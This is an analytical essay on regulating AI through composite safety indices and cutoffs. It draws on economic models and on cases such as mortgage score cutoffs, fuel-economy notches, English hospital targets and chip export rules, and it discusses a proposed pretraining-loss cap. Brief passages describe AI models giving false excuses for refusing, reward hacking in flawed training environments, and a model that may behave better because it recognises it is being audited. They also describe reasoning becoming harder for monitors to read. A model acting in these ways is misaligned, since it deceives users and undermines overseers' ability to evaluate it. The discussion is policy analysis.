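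A floor of 65 on every behaviour forces the developer to raise privacy to 65, which costs $5 million and adds 1 point to the index. The developer still raises equal treatment to 100, but now needs only 3 index points from refusal, which it raises to 77.5. The total cost is $20.5 million. The developer improves privacy only as far as the floor requires, and part of that improvement replaces work on refusal.

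Changing the weights may achieve little. If privacy and equal treatment kept their weights, the developer would spend nothing on honesty unless its weight exceeded 0.6, which would leave less than 0.1 for refusal. Switching to the geometric mean does not help privacy either. The developer's cheapest option would then be to raise equal treatment to 100 and refusal to about 82, for roughly $20.2 million.

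These predictions can change abruptly when costs change. If a point of equal treatment cost $0.3 million instead of $0.2 million, refusal would become the cheapest source of index points, so the developer would raise refusal to 90 and leave equal treatment at 60. A regulator unsure of the costs should try a range of them before relying on the result.

### When each further point costs more

Constant costs are rarely realistic, because developers usually fix the easy faults first. Suppose that raising behaviour *i* by xᵢ points costs kᵢxᵢ²/2, so that the next point costs about kᵢxᵢ. The developer wants to close a gap of *G* index points as cheaply as possible:

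minimise Σ kᵢxᵢ²/2, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = G

At the cheapest solution, the cost of the last point divided by its weight is the same for every behaviour. Otherwise the developer could save money by doing slightly less of one and slightly more of another. If λ is this common value, then kᵢxᵢ/wᵢ = λ, so xᵢ = λwᵢ/kᵢ. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = G/Σ(wⱼ²/kⱼ), and therefore

xᵢ = G(wᵢ/kᵢ)/Σ(wⱼ²/kⱼ)

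The formula applies as long as no score reaches 100. For System C, let *k* be 1, 3, 1 and 0.2 for the four behaviours. The sum in the denominator is 0.16 + 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.28, and the final scores are:

| Behaviour | Start | After the cheapest route, constant costs | After the cheapest route, rising costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 70 | 80 | 81.4 |
| Honesty | 70 | 70 | 72.9 |
| Privacy | 60 | 60 | 65.7 |
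| Equal treatment | 60 | 100 | 74.3 |

With rising costs, every behaviour with a positive weight improves, and the improvement is proportional to its weight divided by its *k*. Small errors in the cost estimates also matter less than under constant costs. Raising the *k* of equal treatment from 0.2 to 0.3 reduces its improvement from 14.3 points to 10.1, whereas a similar change under constant costs reduced it from 40 to zero.

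A behaviour's share of the total index gain is proportional to the square of its weight, because developers improve each behaviour in proportion to its weight and the index then multiplies that improvement by the same weight. Refusal therefore accounts for 57% of System C's gain and honesty for only 11%. Doubling the gap would double every improvement and quadruple the total cost.

Actual costs probably lie between the two cases. A developer may have to pay for a large new dataset before a score improves at all, and then gain the next few points cheaply. Start-up costs like this encourage developers to work on one or two behaviours rather than spread their effort, as they would if costs only rose.

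### Improvements that spill over

Training a model to improve one behaviour usually affects others too, but both calculations assume it doesn't. If a training programme raises each score *i* by aᵢ points, it raises the index by Σ wᵢaᵢ, and the developer will compare programmes by their cost per index point.

Suppose each point of privacy training for System C, at the original constant costs, also raises refusal by 0.6 points. Each $1 million spent on privacy then adds 0.44 to the index (0.2 from privacy and 0.24 from refusal), which is more per dollar than training for refusal directly. After raising equal treatment to 100, the developer would raise privacy to 69, which would also raise refusal to about 75. The total cost would fall to about $17 million.

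Spillovers can also make other behaviours worse. If each point of refusal training lowered honesty by 0.2 points, perhaps because the model learned to give false excuses for refusing, refusal would still be the second-easiest way to gain index points. The developer would raise refusal to about 82, and honesty would fall to about 68. The law would have made System C less honest, and an honesty floor of 65 would not have prevented it.

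The earlier test results are consistent with the idea that improving one behaviour may improve some others and worsen some. Within each of Khan and Hadfield-Menell's benchmarks, models that ranked well on privacy tended to rank well on other harms. This could be because the same training affects several harms, or because some developers work harder on everything. In EuroSafeAI's index, by contrast, Anthropic's high safety scores came with a low score on legitimate questions. A regulator could learn more by training copies of one model on different behaviours and measuring every score before and after.

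### Effort near the cutoff and far from it

A developer must also decide whether passing is worth the cost. With a perfectly accurate test, it will pay for just enough improvement to reach the cutoff, or for none. Test error complicates the choice. Bertola (2024), in *Performance in Pass-Fail Assessments*, models people who face an imprecise test, and the same reasoning applies to a developer. It chooses the improvement *g* that maximises

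value of passing × probability of passing − cost of *g*

The developer keeps improving the system until the cost of a little more improvement equals the resulting gain in the probability of passing, multiplied by the value of passing. This equation can have two sensible solutions: the developer either aims above the cutoff and risks failing by bad luck, or spends little and hopes to pass by good luck.

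Suppose a licence is worth $100 million, raising the index by *g* points costs *g*² million dollars, and the index has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. With a cutoff of 75, developers with different starting points would make these choices:

| Starting index | Improvement | Final index | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0 | 85 | over 99.9% |
| 80 | 0.4 | 80.4 | 99% |
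| 75 | 3.2 | 78.2 | 93% |
| 70 | 6.7 | 76.7 | 78% |
| 68 | 8.1 | 76.1 | 69% |
| 67 | 0 | 67 | under 0.1% |

The developer starting at 68 makes the largest effort in the table, while the one starting at 67 gives up. The developer at 85 has no reason to improve, even if another 5 points would cost little and prevent a great deal of harm. No developer in the table finishes between 67 and 76. Bertola found a similar dip around the pass mark in the results of an exam that about half the candidates passed.

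A more accurate test increases some developers' effort and reduces others'. If the test had no error, developers starting between 65 and 75 would all improve to exactly 75. The developer at 67 would now try to improve, but the one at 75 would no longer need a safety margin. Bertola shows that with normally distributed errors, a small gain in accuracy increases effort only if the candidate's chance of passing is between about 16% and 84%.

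Raising the cutoff makes developers who still expect to pass work harder, but it makes others give up. If the cutoff rose from 75 to 76, the developer starting at 68 would face the same 8-point gap that made the one at 67 give up. Unlimited retests would make it more attractive to hope for a lucky pass.

### Graded consequences

A regulator could instead let consequences vary with the score, for example by allowing a system to serve more of the market as its index rises. Suppose the permitted share rises in a straight line from zero at 70 to the whole market at 90, and access to the whole market is worth $100 million. Each index point in that range is worth $5 million. With the same costs and no test error, the final indices would be:

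| Starting index | With a cutoff of 75 | With graded access |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 75 | 66 |
| 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| 75 | 75 | 77.5 |
| 80 | 80 | 82.5 |
| 85 | 85 | 87.5 |

Graded access leads developers to improve each of the better systems by 2.5 points. It does not lead to any improvement in the system scoring 66, because the improvements its developer could manage would earn it too little access. It also gives the developer of the system scoring 70 less reason to improve it than the cutoff does.

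*Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) compares rules of this kind. In its model, an authority allocates something valuable, such as university places, to people who can first pay to improve themselves. The authority can use a pass mark or give people a chance of success that rises with their score. A developer that cares only about expected profit would value a half chance of a full licence the same as certain access to half the market, so the comparison also applies to rules that grant partial market access.

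They prove that a pass mark is best for the authority under certain conditions. Graded chances encourage improvement at the top, but they turn away some people who have improved and discourage others who would have worked to reach a pass mark. These losses outweigh the gains if scores become steadily rarer above the lowest one the authority would want to accept. The proof also assumes that costs rise with the square of the improvement, as in the example above, and that the authority's benefit rises in a straight line with the score.

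The condition on the spread of scores may not hold for AI. If a legislature sets the minimum score at 75 and most systems on the market already score between 80 and 90, graded consequences could produce more improvement than a cutoff. The model also assumes every improvement is real. The conclusion of *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* leaves to future research the case where people can also falsify their results.

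A regulator could combine the two by banning systems that score below 75 and charging the rest a fee that falls with each point above 75. Developers would then have a reason to bring weak systems up to 75 and to keep improving those that already pass.

### Behaviours that the index leaves out

A model might also behave in ways that no test in the index measures, such as flattering its users or encouraging them to depend on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how rewarding only what is easy to measure can affect unmeasured behaviour. They use the example of paying teachers for their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder, while critics expect teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests do not measure.

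In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks and an employer chooses how strongly to reward measured results. Consider the simplest version, with one measured task, one unmeasured task, no measurement error and some effort on both. If B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

reward = B₁ − mB₂

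Here *m* is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose one more unit of work on refusal is worth $10 million to the public and one more unit on reducing flattery is worth $6 million. If each unit of work on refusal displaces half a unit on flattery, so that *m* is 0.5, the best reward is $7 million. If the same training also reduces flattery, so that *m* is −0.5, the best reward is $13 million. If *m* is 2, the result is −$2 million, so the public would be better off if nobody rewarded refusal.

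Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even when one task is easy to measure. In their example, a homeowner should not offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time if the builder can shift attention freely from careful work to speed and a careless job is worthless. This result holds only if the builder is willing to do some careful work for a fixed wage.

Developers likewise have a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as rude answers, even without a legal reward. Unequal treatment of job applicants is harder to notice, so if the index omits it, a developer under pressure to pass may cut work on it first.

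The assumption that work on one behaviour takes effort away from others holds only partly for AI. A company's safety engineers and testing budget are limited, so a deadline for the official tests can divert both from other work. But one set of training examples may improve several behaviours at once, which an hour of teaching usually cannot do. The regulator needs to know *m* and can estimate it by tracking a few behaviours outside the index before and after the law takes effect.

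The model includes remedies other than weaker rewards. An employer can forbid activities that compete with the important work, or assign easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A regulator could likewise ban training on official test questions. Dividing the work is harder because the same AI system has to behave well on everything, but a law could require a developer to keep a separate team and budget for risks the index does not cover.

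### Why the best weights may not be the most predictive ones

Weights fitted to predict an outcome, like those in a credit score, can become less accurate once people know them. For example, a borrower can spread spending over several credit cards to look less indebted without becoming more likely to repay.

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study this problem with a single measurement. Each person has a natural score and an ability to inflate it, and people inflate their scores more when the decision depends more on those scores. If everyone inflated by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract it. But people differ in their ability to inflate, so a high score may reflect either a high natural score or a lot of inflation.

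In their example, a decision-maker who ignores gaming gives the measurement a coefficient of 1, so one more point on the measurement changes the decision by one point. After repeatedly refitting to new data, the decision-maker settles at 0.7. The best coefficient is lower still, about 0.6, because people then game less and the data become more informative. If natural scores have a variance of 1 and gaming ability, which is unrelated to them, has a variance of 0.87, the average squared error is 0.87 with a coefficient of 1, 0.30 with 0.7 and 0.27 with 0.6.

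The regulator needs discipline to keep the coefficient at 0.6, because a fresh statistical analysis would then recommend about 0.75. A law that required routine refitting, as the lending rules on sound credit scores do, could raise the coefficient again. The regulator would have to account for how developers respond to the new weights at each revision.

A simple pass-fail rule cannot use this remedy directly. Halving every weight and the cutoff leaves every verdict unchanged, so only the relative weights matter. Ball (2019), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, addresses relative weights by extending the analysis to several measurements. If bⱼ is the weight on measurement *j* and δⱼ a person's ability to distort it, the person distorts it by

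dⱼ = bⱼδⱼ

This is the same pattern as in the rising-cost case, where effort was proportional to weight divided by *k*. With a weight of 0.3, a developer with a distortion ability of 10 adds 3 points to its score, while one with an ability of 2 adds 0.6.

Suppose an index combines a count of leaks with an honesty questionnaire. Both are equally good guides to a system's quality if nobody distorts them, but developers' abilities to distort the questionnaire vary twice as much. Solving Ball's equations with all the other spreads set to 1 gives these weights:

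| Choice of weights | Leak count | Questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Most predictive if nobody distorts | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Best for a decision-maker who commits to them in advance | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Most predictive on the data that result | 0.34 | 0.29 |

The weights in this model need not add up to one. The questionnaire's share of the total falls from 50% to 44%. Even the distorted data would justify giving it slightly more weight than the committed decision-maker does, but the extra weight would encourage more distortion. Ball finds that when a separate body publishes the score and others decide how to use it, the score must underweight some measurements and overweight others to remain correct on average.

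Several of Ball's assumptions fit AI developers poorly. People in his model want the highest possible score, whereas a developer facing a cutoff mainly wants to pass. He assumes that the ability to distort is unrelated to quality, but a company with excellent engineers may be better both at making safe systems and at passing tests. He also rules out spillovers by assuming that distorting one measurement does not affect how hard it is to distort another. Most importantly, he assumes that distortion never improves anything. If a developer trains its system to leak fewer phone numbers and the system also leaks fewer in ordinary use, the higher score reflects the improvement the legislature wanted.

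The exact weights in the table would therefore be a poor basis for a statute. A regulator would get more use from the advice behind them, which is to be cautious about giving much weight to a test that some developers can game far more easily than others.

### Real improvement and improvement on the test alone

AI developers can train directly on the behaviour that a test measures. They can write thousands of similar questions, reward the model for good answers and run a copy of the test after every change. This makes it cheaper to improve safety if what the model learns carries over to ordinary use. But the model may learn only the style of the questions, in which case its score rises without making users safer. A developer that wants only to minimise its costs has no reason to prefer one kind of gain to the other.

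*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows how the choice of weights can favour real improvement. In its example, a teacher grades students on homework and an exam. An hour of study adds 2 points to both scores, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to only one. If these effects stay constant and the two scores have equal weight, study raises the grade by 2 points an hour and cheating by 1.5. If the exam has 80% of the weight, cheating on it raises the grade by 2.4 points an hour, compared with 2 for study.

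Changing the weights cannot always solve the problem. If an hour of study added only 1 point to each score, a student could get the same result from 20 minutes of cheating on each. A student who cared only about the grade would then have no reason to study under any grading rule that rewards higher scores. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any rule of this kind can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. Their evaluator has to know how effort turns into scores. A regulator would know this only roughly, and it would differ between developers.

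For privacy, a regulator could combine two different tests, such as a count of phone numbers leaked in conversation and a long task in which an agent handles medical records. Better protection of personal data should raise both scores, but a filter that blocks anything resembling a phone number would raise only one. Weighting the tests equally would make the filter less rewarding for developers.

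Keeping the questions secret may also help. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares exams to police speed checks. If there are few police, announcing their locations at least stops speeding on those roads, but if there are many police or fines are high, keeping the locations secret makes drivers obey the limit everywhere. Likewise, students who find learning difficult learn more if they know what the exam covers, while students who learn easily should be told less. A large AI developer with a valuable licence at stake resembles the students who learn easily, so a regulator could publish the behaviours it tests but not the questions. Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that secrets tend to leak and favour insiders, so the regulator would also need to replace the questions regularly.

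Testers can use new questions to check how much of a gain is real. System C's developer raised its equal treatment score by 40 points for only $8 million. Suppose independent testers write a new test of the same behaviour and find a gain of only 10 points. If the improvement in refusal is real, System C's true index is 72, compared with an official index of 75.

If the law counted only the result on new questions, a real point of equal treatment would cost $0.8 million instead of $0.2 million. Raising the index by one point would cost $8 million through equal treatment, compared with $2.5 million through refusal. The developer would leave equal treatment unchanged and raise refusal from 70 to 90 for $20 million. That is $2 million more than the original route, but the true index would rise by 8 points instead of 5.

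## What firms and hospitals did when a score decided their treatment

Mortgage lenders, carmakers, hospitals and chip designers have all worked under numerical cutoffs, so their behaviour is a check on the least-cost model. Economists usually look first for bunching, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a cutoff. Bunching is good evidence that people responded to the cutoff, but researchers have had to use other data, such as loan defaults, deaths and fuel use on the road, to determine whether those responses improved anything.

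### Mortgage loans on either side of 620

In the 2000s many American lenders treated a credit score of 620 as a dividing line, although a borrower at 620 is hardly safer than one at 619. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) made between 2001 and 2006. Lenders had sold all of these loans through securitisation, which pools loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. The paper focused on loans for which borrowers gave little proof of income or savings. There were roughly twice as many of these loans just above 620 as just below, and those just above defaulted 10–25% more often, although a higher score should mean slightly fewer defaults.

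Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation. Investors bought loans above 620 more readily, so a lender that expected to sell a loan quickly had less reason to check what the score left out, such as the borrower's job security. Consistent with this explanation, defaults did not jump at 620 for loans with full documentation, where a lender had less left to discover. The differences at 620 also largely disappeared while strict lending laws in Georgia and New Jersey made loans harder to securitise.

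Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, used data that included loans the lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and the default rate at cutoffs where the share of loans sold to investors did not jump. They traced the 620 cutoff to guidelines from the 1990s, in which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages, advised extra caution below that score. In their account, lenders turned this advice into a rule about how carefully to screen. A detailed check costs about the same for every applicant but prevents fewer losses as scores rise, so above some score it costs more than it saves.

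A simple example reproduces the pattern. Suppose 1,000 people apply on each side of the line, and 120 in each group would default. Above the line, the lender does a quick check and lends to everyone, so 12% default. Below it, the lender does a detailed check and rejects 500 people, including 70 who would default. Of the 500 loans it makes there, 50 default, or 10%. The lender therefore makes twice as many loans above the line, and they default 20% more often, whether or not it sells any of them.

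In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig answered an early version of the criticism. They found that subprime loans with little documentation took longer to sell if they scored just below 620, which left lenders exposed to default for longer. Bubb and Kaufman's evidence against securitisation as a general explanation for these jumps is strong, but it does not rule out some effect in the part of the market that Keys and colleagues studied.

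The two readings call for different remedies if a legal line has the same effect on AI. If developers stop checking because a pass transfers the risk to customers, the law should keep them liable after their systems pass. Congress acted on similar reasoning in 2010, when it required firms that securitise loans to keep at least 5% of the credit risk, with exemptions for safer mortgages. But if the jump comes from a rule about when to examine systems closely, liability alone may not remove it. A regulator could instead fully examine a random sample of passing systems, or decide that the harm just above the line doesn't justify examining every system.

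A regulator would also have trouble finding such a jump. Researchers could compare loans on either side of 620 because lenders still made loans below it. Under a ban, systems below the cutoff never reach customers, so nobody can observe how much harm they would have done.

### Cars just above a fuel-economy step

The US "gas guzzler" tax on inefficient new cars rises in steps as fuel economy falls. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon (mpg) or more is not taxed, one rated just below 22.5 is taxed $1,000, and the least efficient cars are taxed $7,700. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found more cars than expected just above the steps and fewer just below. If carmakers had ignored the steps, about as many ratings would have ended in .4 as in .5. Light trucks are exempt from the tax, but their ratings also bunched where the window label rounded up to the next whole number.

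Small changes to tyres, lubricants or engine settings can move a car from 22.4 to 22.5 mpg. Over 150,000 miles, that saves about 30 gallons of fuel. If each gallon saved is worth $4 to the driver and everyone else combined, the improvement is worth $120, but the carmaker will spend up to $1,000 on it to get the lower tax, wasting as much as $880 per car. A tax that fell smoothly by $1,000 over the same mile per gallon would justify spending only $100 on that 0.1 mpg improvement. It would also give the maker of a car rated at 21.9 mpg a reason to improve it slightly, which a tax that falls in a single step does not.

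In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Ito and Sallee measured a larger distortion in Japan, where fuel-economy standards loosened in steps as a car's weight increased. Carmakers responded by making vehicles heavier to qualify for an easier standard. Ito and Sallee estimated that they did this to about 10% of vehicles, adding about 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars do more damage to others in a crash, and the estimated cost to society was around $1 billion a year.

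An AI law could create a similar incentive if its cutoff depended on something other than behaviour. Suppose systems with fewer than a million users needed an index score of 65 and larger ones needed 75. A developer whose larger system scored 70 could pass by splitting it into several products, each with its own name and fewer than a million users. The products would behave no better than the original system, and the regulator would have more products to inspect.

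European carmakers gamed the official emissions test even though their penalties depended on average carbon dioxide emissions across the new cars they sold, not on a threshold for each model. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that new cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the test in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Average official emissions fell over that period from about 170 to 120 grams per kilometre, a drop of 29%. Adding the estimated gaps gives road emissions of about 185 and 170 grams, a drop of only 8%. Most of the official reduction therefore occurred only in laboratory tests, where carmakers could use test cars and settings that favoured them.

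### England's hospital stars

From 2001 to 2005, the English government gave each hospital trust, an organisation that runs one or more hospitals, zero to three stars. The rating depended mainly on a short list of key targets, mostly about waiting times. A poor rating could end a manager's career, whereas the US hospital stars mainly help patients choose. The press called the 12 trusts that got no stars in 2001 the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars could later apply for more independence.

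The government wanted almost all patients to leave emergency departments within four hours. Bevan and Hood's *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006) cites audit figures in which the share who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by early 2004, although more people were coming. Reported waits for planned operations also fell.

The government was also spending much more on health care at the time, so the targets may not explain all of the improvement. To separate the two effects, Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland, which also raised spending but did not punish hospitals for missing targets in the same way. *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008) found that long waits for planned treatment fell more in England. A follow-up, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), found no sign that the improvement came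 with worse results for patients or neglect of less closely monitored care.

Bevan and Hood describe several ways in which managers nevertheless met targets without helping patients, or at patients' expense:

- Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Their records showed a spike in arrivals just before eight minutes and a sharp fall just after. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" their times.
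- Each service also decided which calls were life-threatening. The share ranged from under 10% of emergency calls in some areas to over half in others.
- Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four-hour clock started only when they came through the door.
- Bristol Eye Hospital met its target for new appointments by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost some of their sight.

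These responses call for different defences. An auditor can easily spot altered ambulance times from the spike in the raw records. Ambulance services also need a common definition for classifying calls, since a service could otherwise improve its percentage by changing which calls it counted. An AI developer that assembles its own question bank can likewise improve its score by choosing the questions. An auditor checking raw records of first appointments in Bristol would not have found the harm, because it occurred in a part of the service that no target covered.

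National averages, such as those in the comparison with Scotland, can miss harm of this kind. Each of the Bristol patients suffered a serious loss, but there were too few of them to affect the averages. A regulator that judged an AI law only by average scores could miss similar harm, so it also needs a way for individuals to report harm.

Later research suggests that bunching can reflect better care as well as gaming. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), studied English emergency departments, where many patients left just before the four-hour limit. They estimated that the target shortened affected patients' stays by about 20 minutes and led doctors to admit more of them to a ward. Some of those admissions probably served mainly to meet the limit. But deaths within 30 days fell by about 14% among affected patients, which suggests that the spike at four hours came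 partly from faster decisions about seriously ill people.

### Chips redesigned to fit an export rule

In October 2022, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations the chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, and it could do 624 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which gave it a score of 4,992.

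The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia needed to change only one of them. Within about a month it announced the A800, which had the A100's full processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later did the same with the more powerful H100 and sold the result to China as the H800.

The government closed this route in October 2023. It dropped the condition on data exchange and required a licence for any chip with a processing score of at least 4,800. It also added performance density, the processing score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the rule by selling many small, powerful chips. Chips with scores from 2,400 to 4,800 needed clearance if their density was at least 1.6. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold.

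| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange (gigabytes per second) | Restricted by the 2022 rule | Restricted by the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The redesigns reduced what Chinese buyers got, but by very different amounts. The H800's slower data exchange matters most when thousands of chips train one model together, and engineers can partly work around it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using software it wrote to make the most of the slower connections. The H20 was a much larger step down, with about 15% of the H100's processing score. But it could read its memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than raw processing for running a finished model. The 2023 measure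 therefore restricted training more effectively than everyday use.

In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20 as well, this time citing its memory and connection speeds, then allowed sales to resume that summer. Nvidia had responded to the first rule in about a month, while the government took a year to replace it. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cutoff, she would control it the very next day. A regulator with that power can respond faster, but developers can't rely on the published number when planning a product.

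Chip designers can calculate a processing score exactly, but AI developers usually can't predict a behavioural score so precisely. They would have to aim for a safety margin, so their systems would bunch less tightly just past the threshold. The mistake in the 2022 rule could still recur. If a law restricted only systems that were both highly capable and poor at refusing dangerous requests, a developer could escape it by slightly changing whichever measurement was closer to its threshold.

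### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

AI companies are now debating a cutoff for their own models. Large language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems and behaving as their developers want. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment (called a token) that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

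loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity is 2. Lower is better for both measures.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He called for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about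 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test.

That range may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, measured on code from the company's own software, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, so at the faster rate a successor would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

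The case for using loss is that it reflects broad ability in one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which gives them early warning of abilities nobody has tested for yet.

### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but argued that a limit based on it has three drawbacks. One is that loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

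To demonstrate the problem, Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, so it is itself a composite index, though one of ability rather than conduct. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's post by a Chinese technology outlet, gives these figures:

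| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only figures from the same company are comparable. GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

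Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training and the move to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A loss limit would have missed much of that acceleration.

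Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a cap might slow progress. He used 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted the equation

index = a + b × (log of perplexity) + c × (release date)

The coefficient *c*, the yearly growth in the index among models with the same perplexity, was 6.9 points. This is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If a cap had held perplexity constant and everything else had continued as before, the index would have grown about half as fast.

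Ivanov doubts that the result transfers reliably to the leading closed models. The estimate also comes from a period without a cap, when companies could choose freely between improving pretraining and improving reinforcement learning. Under a cap they would probably put more money into reinforcement learning, so Ivanov concludes that the cap could at most halve the rate of progress, though even that might be worthwhile.

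### How a developer could move the number

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make their loss look worse without making their models less useful. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) falls at the end of pretraining, adding other training goals, and testing on data formatted differently from the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a worse figure barely hurts the developer. To lower a score on the capability index, a developer would usually have to make the product worse or report falsely.

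*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme way to game a perplexity limit. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick. They might struggle more with a company that switched its model from predicting one token at a time to predicting several, because the company could have good technical reasons for the change.

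Ordinary design choices also affect the figure. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two equally good models have a loss of 1.2 per word, but one averages 1.5 tokens per word and the other 2. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so a rule that stops models with a loss below 0.7 per token would stop only the second. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

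Larsen and colleagues worry more about advances that companies discover but cannot use. If researchers kept finding better pretraining methods under a cap, a company that later broke the agreement could catch up very quickly, and someone could steal the methods in the meantime. They still support the proposal because a delay has value even if some of it is lost later, and because companies could tighten the standard after seeing how others got around it.

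### Shifting effort to reinforcement learning

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push companies towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Anthropic has linked some recent incidents to flawed environments.

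The direct evidence that stronger pretraining helps is limited, and Kaplan acknowledges that it is preliminary. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through similar later training, then used an automated audit to score their misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. But Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may simply have behaved better for the audit.

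Stronger pretraining also has a risk, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Neither side has tested what happens under an actual cap, so the prediction that companies would shift their effort is based on their incentives, not on observed behavior like the redesigned chips and delayed eye appointments.

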